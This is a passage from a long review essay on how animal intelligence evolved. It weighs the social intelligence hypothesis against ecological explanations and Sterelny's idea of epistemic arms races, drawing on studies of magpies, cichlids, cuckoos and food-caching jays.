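Spotted hyenas are carnivores, only distantly related to monkeys, but they live in large clans with inherited ranks and coalitions. Kay Holekamp, who has studied them in Kenya for decades, has argued that if social life produced the social skills of monkeys, hyenas should have evolved similar ones. They have, to a fair extent. They recognise clan mates individually, and a hyena that joins a fight tends to back the higher-ranking side, which suggests that it knows how the two opponents rank against each other. But Holekamp also questioned the social intelligence hypothesis in a 2007 article, which Ashton and colleagues cite for its review of findings that do not fit the hypothesis.

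In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram, Holekamp and others gave puzzle boxes with food inside to zoo carnivores of 39 species and recorded which animals opened them. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often, but measures of social complexity did not predict success.

Together, the hyena and puzzle-box results suggest that social life improves social skills without making an animal better at everything. The box is a mechanical problem, so it tests only the stronger claim that social demands produced a general-purpose intelligence. That claim matters most for flexible cognition, and it failed this test. However, zoo animals differ in persistence and in familiarity with human objects, and either could affect a species' score.

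Brain sizes in carnivores also give little support to the social explanation. An earlier study of mammals linked sociality to larger brains, but Basava and colleagues describe an analysis including fossils that found no such link across carnivores as a whole. It traced the apparent pattern to the dog family, so the pattern may reflect a single evolutionary event.

Basava and colleagues also list results from other groups of animals, which don't consistently support either the social or the ecological explanation. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones. Among reptiles other than birds, solitary species also have larger brains, and habitat complexity doesn't predict brain size. Whales and dolphins that live in middle-sized groups have larger brains than those in the loosest or biggest groups. One possible reason for these mixed results is that "social" covers very different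 ways of living. An ant colony of relatives, a pair of breeding birds and a troop of baboons make different demands on memory, and in some social groups the division of labour could reduce what each animal needs to know.

Birds of the crow family provide a small but well-matched contrast. Ashton and colleagues report that pinyon jays, which are highly social, beat less social relatives at reversal learning and at transitive inference (working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C). One of the less social species was Clark's nutcracker, which depends heavily on the seeds it buries. If storing food, rather than social life, selected for flexibility, nutcrackers should have done at least as well. But the reversal study covered only three species, which could have performed differently for many other reasons.

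### Magpies in larger groups

Comparisons within a species remove much of this uncertainty, because the animals share most of their ancestry, anatomy and diet. In the best-known example, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild Western Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 members (*Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*).

The researchers gave the birds four tasks. A bird had to go around an obstacle to reach food, which tested inhibition, learn which colour of lid went with a reward, adjust when the researchers switched the colours, and remember which of several wells held food. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the researchers combined the results into a single score. Birds in larger groups had higher scores. Body size, wariness of new objects, time spent at the task and amount of food eaten did not explain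 the difference.

They also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest. The link with group size appeared only as the birds grew older, which suggests that living in a large group develops a bird's abilities, not just that clever families have large groups. Females with higher scores had more successful nests, more fledglings and more young that survived to independence. The score predicted a female's breeding success better than her body mass or foraging efficiency.

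Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asked whether the common factor behind the four tasks is cognitive or motivational. All four used food rewards and were scored by how many trials a bird needed, so a bird that cared more about food might have scored better by paying closer attention. The researchers' checks do not settle this, because food intake does not measure appetite.

The 56 birds also provide fewer than 56 independent cases for the group-size comparison, because group size varies only between the 14 groups, and birds in one group share a territory, a food supply and often parents. Large groups might have better territories. Ashton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not manipulate group size, and that larger groups might have better food even if they do not have more of it. They suggest moving eggs or chicks between groups as the cleanest test, although this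 would work only in species whose parents accept the newcomers.

Later studies of the same population support the link but complicate the explanation. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports that group size again predicted performance at 300 days but not at 100 or 200. Measures of each bird's own social contacts were better predictors. Fledglings scored higher if they responded to the calls of more group members or received aggression from more of them. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, adults that had aggressive encounters with more group members were worse at learning an association, while those attacked more often in the breeding season were better at it. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* reports that encounters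 with other groups and other species were unrelated to performance.

That last result slightly supports the social explanation, because it suggests that life inside the group matters, rather than the number of birds an individual meets. The results on aggression are harder to interpret, because the correlations don't show whether the aggression or the difference in learning came first. Being attacked could teach a bird to read warning signs, but poor learners could also get into more fights.

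Even if living in a group improves a magpie's cognition, it need not make later generations cleverer. If the cleverest females are clever mainly because they grew up in large groups, their daughters will gain little from having clever mothers, however many chicks those mothers raise. Selection could still favour birds whose brains respond more strongly to group life. The magpie work is consistent with this possibility but has not tested it.

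The breeding advantage also does not hold in every species. Several of the same researchers tested 38 southern pied babblers, African birds that also live in groups and breed cooperatively, and found that birds with higher general cognitive performance had lower fledging success (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*).

### Crowded and scattered cichlids

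In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in fish, using brains instead of test scores. They studied *Neolamprologus brevis*, a cichlid from Lake Tanganyika that lives in empty snail shells and seldom goes more than half a metre from home. At one site, shells cover the lake bed and the fish live packed together. At another, 14 kilometres away, shells lie more than ten metres apart on open sand, and most fish live in pairs.

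The researchers filmed 17 fish and measured the brains of 43 others:

| Measure | Crowded site | Scattered site |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours within 50 cm | 5.89 | 0.88 |
| Social acts per minute | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Feeding acts per minute | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brain volume at average body weight | 17% larger | baseline |

The telencephalon, a part of the forebrain involved in social decisions, was also about 15% larger relative to the rest of the brain at the crowded site. The hypothalamus, which helps regulate hormones and pair behaviour, was about 10% smaller. The fish fed at similar rates, so extra food probably does not explain the larger brains.

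The design rules out ancestry and diet as explanations about as well as a field study can. But it compares only one crowded site with one scattered site, so measuring more fish would not separate the effect of crowding from that of any other difference between the sites. Predation is the obvious alternative explanation, because predators can alter both the brains and the social lives of fish, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how dangerous either site was. They say that several sites of each kind are needed, and that their data cannot show whether company enlarges the brain or larger-brained fish cope better with company.

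The counts are also an imperfect measure of which population is more social. The crowded fish have more encounters, many of them probably quarrels between neighbours, but they do not form stable groups. The scattered fish mostly live with a long-term mate, a kind of relationship that some studies have linked to larger brains in birds. A version of the social brain hypothesis based on pair bonds might therefore have predicted the opposite result.

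Evidence from the wider cichlid family is inconclusive. Ma and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 related species in which cooperative breeders did not have larger brains than the others. Fish brains also change a good deal within a lifetime, so growing up in a crowd could explain the difference between the two sites.

### Adding the studies together

Many of the studies are small, and their results conflict. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) pooled 584 effect sizes from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. Each effect size shows how strongly a measure of social life is associated with a measure of cognition. The four meta-analyses found a positive relationship in comparisons between species, within species and between animals raised in different conditions. The strength of the relationship did not differ significantly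 between brain measures and test scores, between group size and other measures of social life, between kinds of animal, or between captivity and the wild.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the social explanation, but it doesn't compare the two explanations. Even if sociality is positively related to cognition, foraging could be related to it just as strongly or more so. Pooling the studies would also leave nearly all of the confounds described above in place. If larger groups tend to hold better territories, averaging a hundred studies of group size will give a more precise estimate with the same bias. The failure to find differences between methods is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since showing that two sets of noisy results are the same takes a great deal of data.

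Basava and colleagues point out that the vast majority of studies in the sample concern primates, other mammals and birds, and that insects are the only invertebrates. Cephalopods, the strongest case against the hypothesis, are absent. The pooled literature therefore shows how sociality and cognition are related in groups that researchers chose to study partly because they are social and clever.

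*The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, a preprint by Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, reanalysed 28 published papers containing meta-analyses on animal cognition, including the one on social intelligence. It looked for two signs of selective publication, which were larger effects in smaller studies and larger effects in earlier studies. Where it found either, it estimated what the average effect would have been without it. Of the 31 averages that had been statistically significant, 18 lost their significance after the correction. That rate is a reason to be cautious about any one of these results, but it doesn't show whether a particular result would remain significant.

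Mizuno and colleagues also estimated the power of the individual studies, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. It averaged 17%, or 9% after correcting for publication bias. Low power makes significant results rare, and those that do occur exaggerate the effect. At 17% power, the true effect is about as large as the study's standard error, $\sigma$. An estimate must be at least $1.96\,\sigma$ to be significant, which is nearly double the true effect. At 9% power, the true effect is only about $0.6\,\sigma$, so a significant estimate must exaggerate it more than threefold.

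These figures may be too pessimistic for the question here. Many of the 28 papers concern laboratory rodents and topics such as stress, sleep and diet, which have little to do with how intelligence evolved. The calculation also treats the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect in every study. If sociality matters a lot in some species and not at all in others, studies of the species where it matters have more power than the calculation suggests. Still, the magpie, babbler and cichlid studies are all small, so their estimates would probably shrink in replications.

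### Does performing well pay?

Both the social and the ecological hypotheses assume that cleverer individuals leave more offspring. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that tested animals of 26 species and then tracked how they fared. Of 211 relationships between a cognitive measure and survival, breeding or a proxy for them, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Of the other 62, 48 favoured better performers and 14 favoured worse ones. Leadbeater and Thornton summarise the review as showing that 70% of studies found no effect, but the percentage refers to relationships, and one study can report several.

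These results leave it unclear how often cognition affects fitness. If none of the 211 relationships were real, we would expect about five significant results in each direction by chance, and there were many more, especially in the positive direction. If all of them were real but the studies had only 17% power, about 83% would fail to reach significance, which is more than actually did. A count of significant results can't distinguish weak selection in nearly every case from strong selection in a few.

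Larger studies in the review were less likely to report an effect, which does count against the positive results. Real effects should become easier to detect as samples grow, so this suggests that some findings from small studies are flukes, published because they were significant. Madden and colleagues suspect that the published record overstates how common real effects are. None of the studies had registered its analysis in advance, and 43 of the 62 significant relationships were restricted in some way, such as to one sex or age group. The magpie result is similarly restricted to females.

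Effects were also more common for survival than for reproduction. After adjusting for sample size and other differences, Madden and colleagues estimated the chance of a significant result at about 43% for survival and 9% for reproduction. The best ecological case, chickadees getting through the winter, concerns survival, while the magpie, babbler and jackdaw studies concern breeding. The ecological evidence might therefore look stronger partly because survival is easier to measure. Studies of reproduction mostly count the young from a single year, which can be a poor guide to lifetime totals in birds that breed for many years.

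Group living may hide the benefits of intelligence. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* points out that in social species many individuals can profit from the decisions of a few skilled ones, by copying them or following them to food. If one magpie finds a new source of food and the rest of its group eats there too, its cleverness improves the whole group's breeding success, and a comparison between group members will show little or no advantage. This sharing would also weaken selection for cleverness, unless the companions are mostly relatives or the finder keeps a larger share. An animal that finds, hides and eats its food alone does not share the benefit, which may be one reason why chickadees have provided clearer evidence of selection than any social species so far.

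## Hostile environments and epistemic arms races

A solitary octopus still has to deal with crabs that hide from it and fish that hunt it, and both adapt to what octopuses do. Comparing social with solitary species reveals little about this kind of pressure, because it can come from an animal's own group or from other species. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny put this pressure at the centre of his account of how cognition evolved, and argued that thought is a response to threat. Enemies and competitors do physical harm, but they also make the world harder to know, because they hide, lie and disguise themselves. An environment is hostile in this sense when it contains agents who gain by making an animal's information unreliable.

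### From single cues to belief-like states

Sterelny begins with the simplest way to control behaviour, which he calls a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach runs when its sensory hairs register a gust of air, such as the one a striking toad produces. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne's review of Sterelny's book, gives the example of some ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect oleic acid, which ant corpses give off as they decay. These systems need few resources and work well in a transparent environment, where the cues an animal can sense correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it.

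In a translucent environment, things that matter in the same way can produce different cues, and things that matter in opposite ways can produce the same one. This can happen without an enemy, as when thin ice looks like thick ice, but often the cause is another organism with something to gain. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes two of Sterelny's examples. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and predators produce the same sequence to lure them. Ants attack intruders that lack the colony's chemical signals, and some parasitic beetles get past them by mimicking those signals.

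Browne distinguishes between polluting an animal's information by hiding what is true and by supplying what is false. False information is usually worse. If a predator merely hides its smell, a prey animal with a good nose is no worse off than one without, apart from the resources the nose uses. A firefly that follows a false signal to its death would have been safer if it did not follow flashes at all.

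An animal can defend itself against deception by responding to several cues together instead of one, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. His example is the reed warbler, a small bird whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs in. When deciding whether to throw out a suspicious egg, the warbler takes account of the egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

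Using several cues makes an animal harder to deceive. Suppose an animal has three independent cues, each right 80% of the time, and goes with the majority. It is right about 90% of the time. If a deceiver reverses one cue, so that cue is right only 20% of the time, the majority is still right about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an animal relying on the corrupted cue alone. The advantage disappears if the deceiver can corrupt all the cues together, so they need to be hard to fake at the same time. For example, a cuckoo may have to match both the colour and the size of its host's eggs.

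Robust tracking improves an animal's information but leaves its response unchanged. Sterelny adds response breadth, the capacity to respond to the same thing in more than one way. On noticing a predator, an animal might flee, approach, or carry on feeding more watchfully, depending partly on its own condition. An animal with both capacities has what he calls decoupled representations, internal states that track the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. He regards these as belief-like.

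Hostility gives animals a direct reason to track their environment better, but a less direct reason to have a wider range of responses. A warbler can use five cues to judge an egg and still have only two options, keeping it or rejecting it. One connection is that an enemy can exploit a fixed response as well as a fixed cue. Kenneth Catania showed in 2009 how the tentacled snake of Southeast Asia does this to fish, which flee by bending their bodies away from a disturbance in the water. The snake twitches part of its body on one side of the fish, which sends the fish towards its mouth on the other. A fish with several escape moves would be harder to trap, although each extra move would slow its decision.

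### Signals as manipulation

The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs supplied much of the background to this argument. In 1978 they attacked the assumption that animals signal to share information, arguing that a signal evolves because it makes another animal do something that benefits the signaller, whether or not the other animal learns anything true. Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, cites their 1984 paper on the point that much animal signalling is attempted manipulation.

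That paper also considered the receiver's side. An animal gains by predicting what others are about to do. Krebs and Dawkins called this mind-reading, although it requires no concept of a mind. A dog that sees another dog bare its teeth can retreat before the bite. But once dogs retreat from bared teeth, a dog that isn't going to bite can benefit from baring its teeth, and its opponents then benefit from telling real threats from empty ones. Krebs and Dawkins expected this kind of conflict to produce loud, exaggerated signals. Where both sides gain from accurate communication, they expected signals to become quiet and to take little energy, since the receiver is willing to listen.

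An epistemic arms race is the repeated evolution of better deception on one side and better detection on the other. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out in 1979 that the two sides of an arms race often face unequal pressure. One reason, which they called the life-dinner principle, is that a fox that loses a chase loses a meal, but a rabbit that loses it dies, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. Selection also favours a deceptive predator or parasite when it is rare, because most of its victims' ancestors never met one, while all of its own ancestors had to succeed against victims.

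Deception between species needs honest signals to exploit, just as deception within a group needs cooperators. As Browne notes, an edible moth gains nothing by copying the colours of a toxic one unless those colours signal poison.

### When it pays to check

In the example of the two patches, food lies in patch A 60% of the time. A smell that costs 0.1 to use indicates the right patch 80% of the time, so following it earns 0.70 against 0.60 for always going to A. Now suppose a rival reverses the smell 30% of the time. The animal ends up in the right patch if the smell was right and the rival left it alone, or if the smell was wrong and the rival reversed it:

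$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

Following the smell earns 0.52 after the cost of 0.1, so the animal would do better to ignore it. But suppose the animal can also check the smell against another cue, such as the rival's tracks, and the check undoes eight of every nine reversals. The animal's accuracy then rises to 0.78. If the smell and the check together cost 0.15, it earns 0.63, which is more than it would earn by ignoring the smell. The table gives the payoffs for different amounts of deception.

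| Share of smells reversed | Follow the smell | Follow and check | Always go to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Checking becomes the best choice once the rival reverses more than about 9% of smells. An animal that cannot check does better to ignore smell once the rival reverses more than one in six. Hostility can therefore favour either more cognition or none, depending on whether a good enough check is available. At 30% reversal, given how much checking reduces the payoff, a check must undo at least 72% of the reversals to be worth using. An animal whose check undid only half would earn 0.56, less than if it ignored smell. If the rival also defeats the check, an animal that checks earns 0.47, less than one that trusts smell or one that ignores it.

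These figures hold the rival's behaviour fixed, but a rival would respond. If reversing the smell takes effort and benefits rivals only when animals follow it, rivals have no reason to tamper once everyone ignores smells. The smell then becomes reliable again, and animals that follow it prosper. Without a check, the population could hover around the point where rivals reverse one smell in six and following smells works as well as ignoring them. Moderate deception could then persist indefinitely without producing cleverer animals.

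Sterelny predicts more elaborate cognition only where its benefits outweigh its disadvantages and selection has the means to produce it. Spurrett therefore stresses that a hostile environment alone does not support any general prediction. Whether hostility explains much about actual animals depends on how often these conditions hold.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

Cuckoos and the birds they exploit are the standard example of an epistemic arms race. According to Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, laying eggs in other birds' nests evolved three times among cuckoos, and the races with their hosts vary widely. When a common cuckoo hatches, it pushes the hosts' eggs and young out of the nest, so the hosts lose the whole brood and spend weeks feeding the cuckoo chick.

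In the 1980s, Nick Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs in the nests of cuckoo hosts. Reed warblers were more likely to reject models that looked unlike their own eggs, which explains why cuckoos that use reed warblers have evolved eggs resembling theirs. Other results suggest that cuckoos caused this discrimination. Seed-eaters, whose food does not suit a young cuckoo, and other unsuitable hosts rejected few odd eggs. Meadow pipits and white wagtails in Iceland, where cuckoos do not breed, were also less discriminating than the same species in Britain.

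Rejecting an egg is risky because warblers sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake. In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Alejandro Kacelnik calculated that rejecting a well-matched egg benefits a warbler only if the rate of parasitism exceeds a threshold between 19% and 41% of nests. The average rate in Britain was about 6%, and warblers tended to accept well-matched eggs. They rejected them more often after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, a sign that parasitism is much more likely. As with the two patches, a suspicious-looking egg is informative but does not justify acting on its own, though it can when combined with another cue.

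The warblers are also relevant to Sterelny's claim that selection can favour a tracking system that makes more mistakes, so long as they do little harm, if the system controls only one kind of behaviour. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* argues that this claim, when stated so generally, commits the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how common each situation is. A warbler loses much less by throwing out one of its own eggs than by raising a cuckoo. But where cuckoos are rare, a warbler that rejected every doubtful egg would throw out its own so often that it would lose more than it saved. The same paper partly vindicates Sterelny's further claim that selection favours more reliable tracking when the information serves many behaviours instead of one.

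Reed warblers that would reject a slightly wrong egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks could do hosts more harm than good. If hosts learned what their chicks look like from their first brood, a pair whose first nest contained a cuckoo would learn to recognize cuckoos as their young, because the young cuckoo disposes of its nestmates. They would then reject their own chicks in every later year. Hosts do better by feeding whatever is in the nest. The obstacle isn't universal, since some Australian hosts abandon or remove cuckoo chicks, but Lotem's argument shows how an enemy can make learning harmful by controlling what the animal learns from.

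This arms race has mostly produced specialised traits, such as patterned eggshells in cuckoos and skill at telling eggs apart in their hosts. A cuckoo needs little intelligence to deceive its host because the mimicry depends on the pigment in its eggshell. Parasitic cuckoos have smaller brains for their size than cuckoos that raise their own young.

Hosts do show some flexible learning. Davies and Justin Welbergen showed in 2009 that reed warblers become more inclined to mob a cuckoo after seeing neighbours mob one. Female cuckoos come in grey and reddish forms, and Rose Thorogood and Davies found in 2012 that watching neighbours mob one form did not make warblers wary of the other. The rarer form therefore has an advantage, which helps to explain why both exist. The cuckoos' colours have plausibly evolved in response to the hosts' learning. But this learning improves recognition of one enemy,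 and nothing suggests that the birds are more versatile in other parts of their lives.

### Jays and ravens that hide food from thieves

Birds that store food and steal one another's stores provide a better case for flexible behaviour. They are stealing food from members of their own species, so the problem is both social and ecological. Western scrub-jays remember where they have seen others hide food, and even a skilled thief has neighbours that steal from it.

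In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub-jays hide food either in private or with another jay watching, and later let them recover it alone. Jays that had been watched moved much of their food to new places, but only if they had stolen from other birds in the past. Jays that had watched others hide food but never had a chance to steal it did not move theirs. Emery and Clayton suggested that the thieves used their own experience to anticipate what a watcher might do. In 2006, Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton had jays hide food in one tray in front of one observer and in another in front of a second. When one of these observers was present at recovery, the storers mainly moved food from the tray that bird had seen, so they seemed to keep track of what each observer knew.

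In 2012, Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk proposed a simpler explanation, using a simulated bird that could not attribute knowledge to others. Its general urge to hide food rose with stress, which came from the presence and rank of onlookers and from failed attempts to find food. It also forgot hiding places at a realistic rate. Like real jays, it moved its food more after being watched, and its behaviour depended on how dominant the onlooker was and how close it had been. If this explanation is right, moving food is a by-product of stress and forgetting, and is poor evidence that jays use information about thieves.

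James Thom and Clayton tested the central assumption of the stress model in 2013. They again found that scrub-jays preferentially moved the food they had been watched hiding. In a second experiment, they found no effect of stress on how much food the birds hid. This is strong evidence against the model as it stood, because the model needs stress to increase hiding. But the group of birds was small, so the experiment could have missed an effect, and a different kind of stress might matter. The wider evidence is also mixed. In 2021, a team that included Clayton reported little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their stores by responding to what a watching bird can see or wants to eat.

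Ravens also steal one another's stores. In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole into a neighbouring room, then let them hide food while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from that room. The ravens guarded their stores as they did when another bird was visibly watching, but only when the peephole was open. They could not have been reacting to a competitor's posture or gaze, because no competitor was present. They could have been following a learned rule about open peepholes, but they had learned about the peephole by looking through it, not by losing food to birds behind it.

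Whatever the birds understand, their behaviour fits Sterelny's argument better than a cuckoo's does. They track who is watching and from where, and they can respond by waiting, choosing a more distant or hidden place, or coming back to move the food later. A likely reason is that the opponents are of the same kind. A cuckoo can improve its deception by changing its eggshell without becoming any cleverer. A jay is both thief and victim, so the memory that helps it find other birds' food also helps it anticipate theft, and any improvement spreads to both sides of the race. If so, hostility most often favours general intelligence when it comes from similar animals, although two groups of birds are too few to establish that.

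### What counts as a belief, and whether hostility produced it

Sterelny's account of hostility is also an account of how belief-like states evolved, so it depends on having identified those states correctly. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that response breadth is the right test for them. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight, or merely become more alert. This looks like one representation with several possible responses, but the monkey may instead be distinguishing a nearby eagle from a distant one and giving a fixed response to each, in which case neither representation is decoupled from behaviour. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau considers this fair but prefers a different test, on which a representation is decoupled when it leads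 to different actions in combination with different wants. For example, an animal might go to the same fruit tree for shade when hot and for food when hungry.

The choice of test affects how early we date belief-like states. Sterelny conjectured that they might not have emerged until great apes began to track one another's states of mind, which would fit a social arms race. On Papineau's test they could be much older. A rat might learn to press a lever when a bell rings if it is hungry, and to pull a chain at the same bell if it is thirsty. It can use the sound for both ends only because it has learned what each action brings. A rat that pressed the lever merely out of habit would press it at the bell whether it was hungry or not. Papineau thinks that rats can learn what their actions bring, and that Sterelny's own discussion of rats implies this.

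If Papineau is right, having many needs may explain belief-like states better than having enemies. An animal that must find food, water and shelter in the same place can use information that serves all three needs, even if no other animal is trying to mislead it. But having many needs isn't enough either. Papineau gives the example of frogs, which catch flies, steer round obstacles and leap away from looming shapes, but use different visual information for each.

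Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition of decoupled representation does not capture belief-like states, and that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. If nearly every animal has decoupled representations, the particular enemies that apes or ravens face cannot explain why these lineages have them. Hostility could still have contributed to their origin, since early animals may have had predators, or made them more sophisticated later.

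In a thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen, arguing that the account doesn't need major revision. He concedes that it gives few details about how simple control shades into complex control, and that sensing and acting are sometimes less distinct than Sterelny implies. Much of this dispute is about what counts as "belief-like". Evidence about jays or warblers will not settle it, because both sides can accept all the observations.

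### Why the argument should also cover desires

Sterelny does not extend his argument from beliefs to desires. The parts of an animal's body succeed or fail together, so none gains by deceiving the others. He concludes that selection tends to make the body's internal signals clean and reliable. An animal that can trust its sensations of thirst, hunger and cold can get by with a built-in ranking of these drives, and rarely needs to represent its goals. He allows that humans and perhaps some other species do more than this.

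Spurrett (2015) replies that an internal environment can be translucent without being hostile. Artificial sweeteners set off the receptors that detect digestible sugar. The signal from salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. Warmth and cold have separate receptors, and cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the human nose but 4 to 1 on the cheeks. The brain has to combine these signals to work out whether the body needs warming, which is the kind of robust tracking that Sterelny describes for the outside world.

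Even with perfect internal signals, an animal would still have to decide what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A meal provides water as well as energy, but getting it takes time and may involve passing a predator. Even with accurate information about all of this, the animal would have to weigh one option against another. A fixed ranking of drives does this crudely, and Spurrett points out that other animals can exploit it just as they exploit a fixed response to a cue. He proposes that animals need a general sensitivity to reward so that they can compare the expected returns of quite different actions.

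His 2018 paper adds that the inside of an animal can be hostile after all, because the genes in one body do not always have the same interests and any sizeable animal is home to other organisms. Sterelny himself had described a barnacle that chemically castrates the crab it lives in and makes it behave like a female, although he used the example to make a point about genes.

Papineau raises a different difficulty. He cannot find the sharp line that Sterelny draws between drives and preferences. Sterelny says that preferences, unlike drives, allow an animal to learn new wants, but many birds and mammals come to value anything that has regularly preceded a reward, such as a landmark on the way to food. Papineau thinks that humans can want more things than other animals mainly because they can represent more things.

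Spurrett's argument seems sound, and it implies that hostility is a less important driver of flexible cognition as a whole. Deceivers give animals a good reason to gather more and better information. But the need to choose well among many responses comes mostly from having many needs and many ways to meet them, each with its own drawbacks, and animals would face that problem even without deceivers.

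### Cooperation under threat of cheating

Sterelny gave cooperation a larger role than deception in humans. As Browne describes the 2003 book, humans dealt with a hostile world mainly by cooperating, and a great increase in cooperation at least 500,000 years ago changed which abilities selection favoured. Everyone in a group benefits if all signal honestly, but each member benefits even more by deceiving others who remain honest. Groups that overcame this problem lived in a more transparent environment, which they improved further with language and other tools for sharing knowledge.

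In a later essay for the National Humanities Center, *The Evolved Apprentice*, Sterelny describes an arms race like the one in McNally and colleagues' simulated games, where cooperators needed intelligence to avoid being cheated. Vigilance selects for intelligence, but more intelligent companions can also disguise their cheating better, so vigilance must improve further. Larger groups and a greater division of labour make cheats harder to spot.

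Sterelny sets out this argument but says it exaggerates the difficulty of identifying cheats, at least in small groups. In a village, everybody knows who they are, and the hard part is finding someone willing to confront them. He also thinks hunting would soon have exposed anyone who shirked. By about 400,000 years ago, people were killing large animals with short-range weapons, which required them to work closely together under stress and danger, sometimes for days. He sees coordination as the greater challenge. Hunters had to know the prey and the terrain, make and use the tools, and judge one another's skills and intentions well enough to act together.

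Sterelny's argument rests on what life in small Pleistocene groups was probably like, and nobody can measure how often cheats escaped notice. Because it covers only small groups, it does not show that vigilance mattered little once people began to deal regularly with strangers. But it is a notable retreat from the idea that deception drove the growth of human intelligence. On Sterelny's account, the information hunters most needed was as much about animals and tools as about people, and they needed to understand their companions mainly to work with them.

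In *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, Stich (2004) explains that Sterelny separates understanding what someone says from accepting it. Even a liar wants to be understood, so neither side gains by obscuring the grammar, and selection can make understanding easier. Sterelny thinks a specialised mechanism might then be enough for this task. Deciding whether to believe what is said is different, because the speaker may have a reason to mislead.

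Stich questions Sterelny's account of understanding, which requires listeners to recognise what a speaker intends to communicate. Three-year-olds understand much of what people say to them, yet they usually fail tests of whether they grasp that others can have false beliefs, and some researchers conclude that they have no beliefs about beliefs at all. The objection is strong if many researchers are right about what these tests show. It does not affect the point about interests, since child and parent both gain when the child understands the words, however the child does so.

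## Models that combine social and ecological causes

Hunters who must understand animals, tools and one another at once do not fit neatly into either the social or the ecological explanation. The same is true of many other animals, because groups often solve ecological problems. Dunbar stresses that groups protect animals from predators, and *Influencing cognitive performance via social interactions* notes that they can also help animals get food and shelter and use less energy to keep warm. Lindenfors and colleagues summarise the standard account of primate groups, in which females go where there is food and safety, and males go where the females are. Each animal then has to feed among companions who want the same food.

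In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) note that every main hypothesis has sound evidence behind it, and suggest that the hypotheses describe different parts of one history. Some identify the pressure that selected for larger brains, some a physiological limit that a lineage had to overcome, and some an opportunity that opened up once brains were larger. A richer diet, for example, could have supplied the energy for a larger brain, which could later have made tool use possible. The scheme favors social causes, since Dunbar and Shultz treat the difficulty of holding bonded groups together as the background to all the rest. A critic could assign the roles differently, with foraging as the pressure and stable groups as the opportunity.

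The balance of social and ecological pressures may also have differed between brain regions. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* found that the distance a primate species travels each day, a proxy for how hard foraging is, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two regions at the front of it. Population density, a proxy for social demands, had about as large an effect as travel distance on one of these regions, the frontal pole. It had a much smaller effect on the whole brain and no significant effect on the other region.

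The claim that both social and ecological causes mattered is hard to test without specifying how each contributed and how much. Researchers have tried to do this with a few formal models, mostly of humans.

### A brain that has to pay for itself

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. It follows a population of females through life:

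1. Each female's body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The energy she has to spend rises with her body size.
2. She spends some of it on maintaining her tissues and the rest on growth. Her genes determine what share of the growth energy each tissue gets at each age, and these shares evolve.
3. Part of the energy her brain uses goes into learning and remembering skills for getting more energy.
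4. Greater skill raises her energy budget, which lets her grow and reproduce more.

Most of the energy requirements in the model come from measurements. According to the parameters in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), a kilogram of brain needs about 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. González-Forero assumes that half of this goes into skills, and that remembering a terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year. A brain of 1.28 kg can therefore hold about 0.5 × 313 × 1.28 / 50 ≈ 4 terabytes. This figure covers only skills for getting energy, whereas a rough estimate for everything the human neocortex can store is 600 terabytes.

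Females use their skills on four kinds of challenge. The table shows the mix that best reproduced modern humans, and how replacing some of the ecological challenges with a social one affected brain size.

| Challenge | Share in the best fit | Effect on brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% | baseline |
| With a partner against nature | 30% | smaller |
| Alone against a rival | 0% | larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays off |
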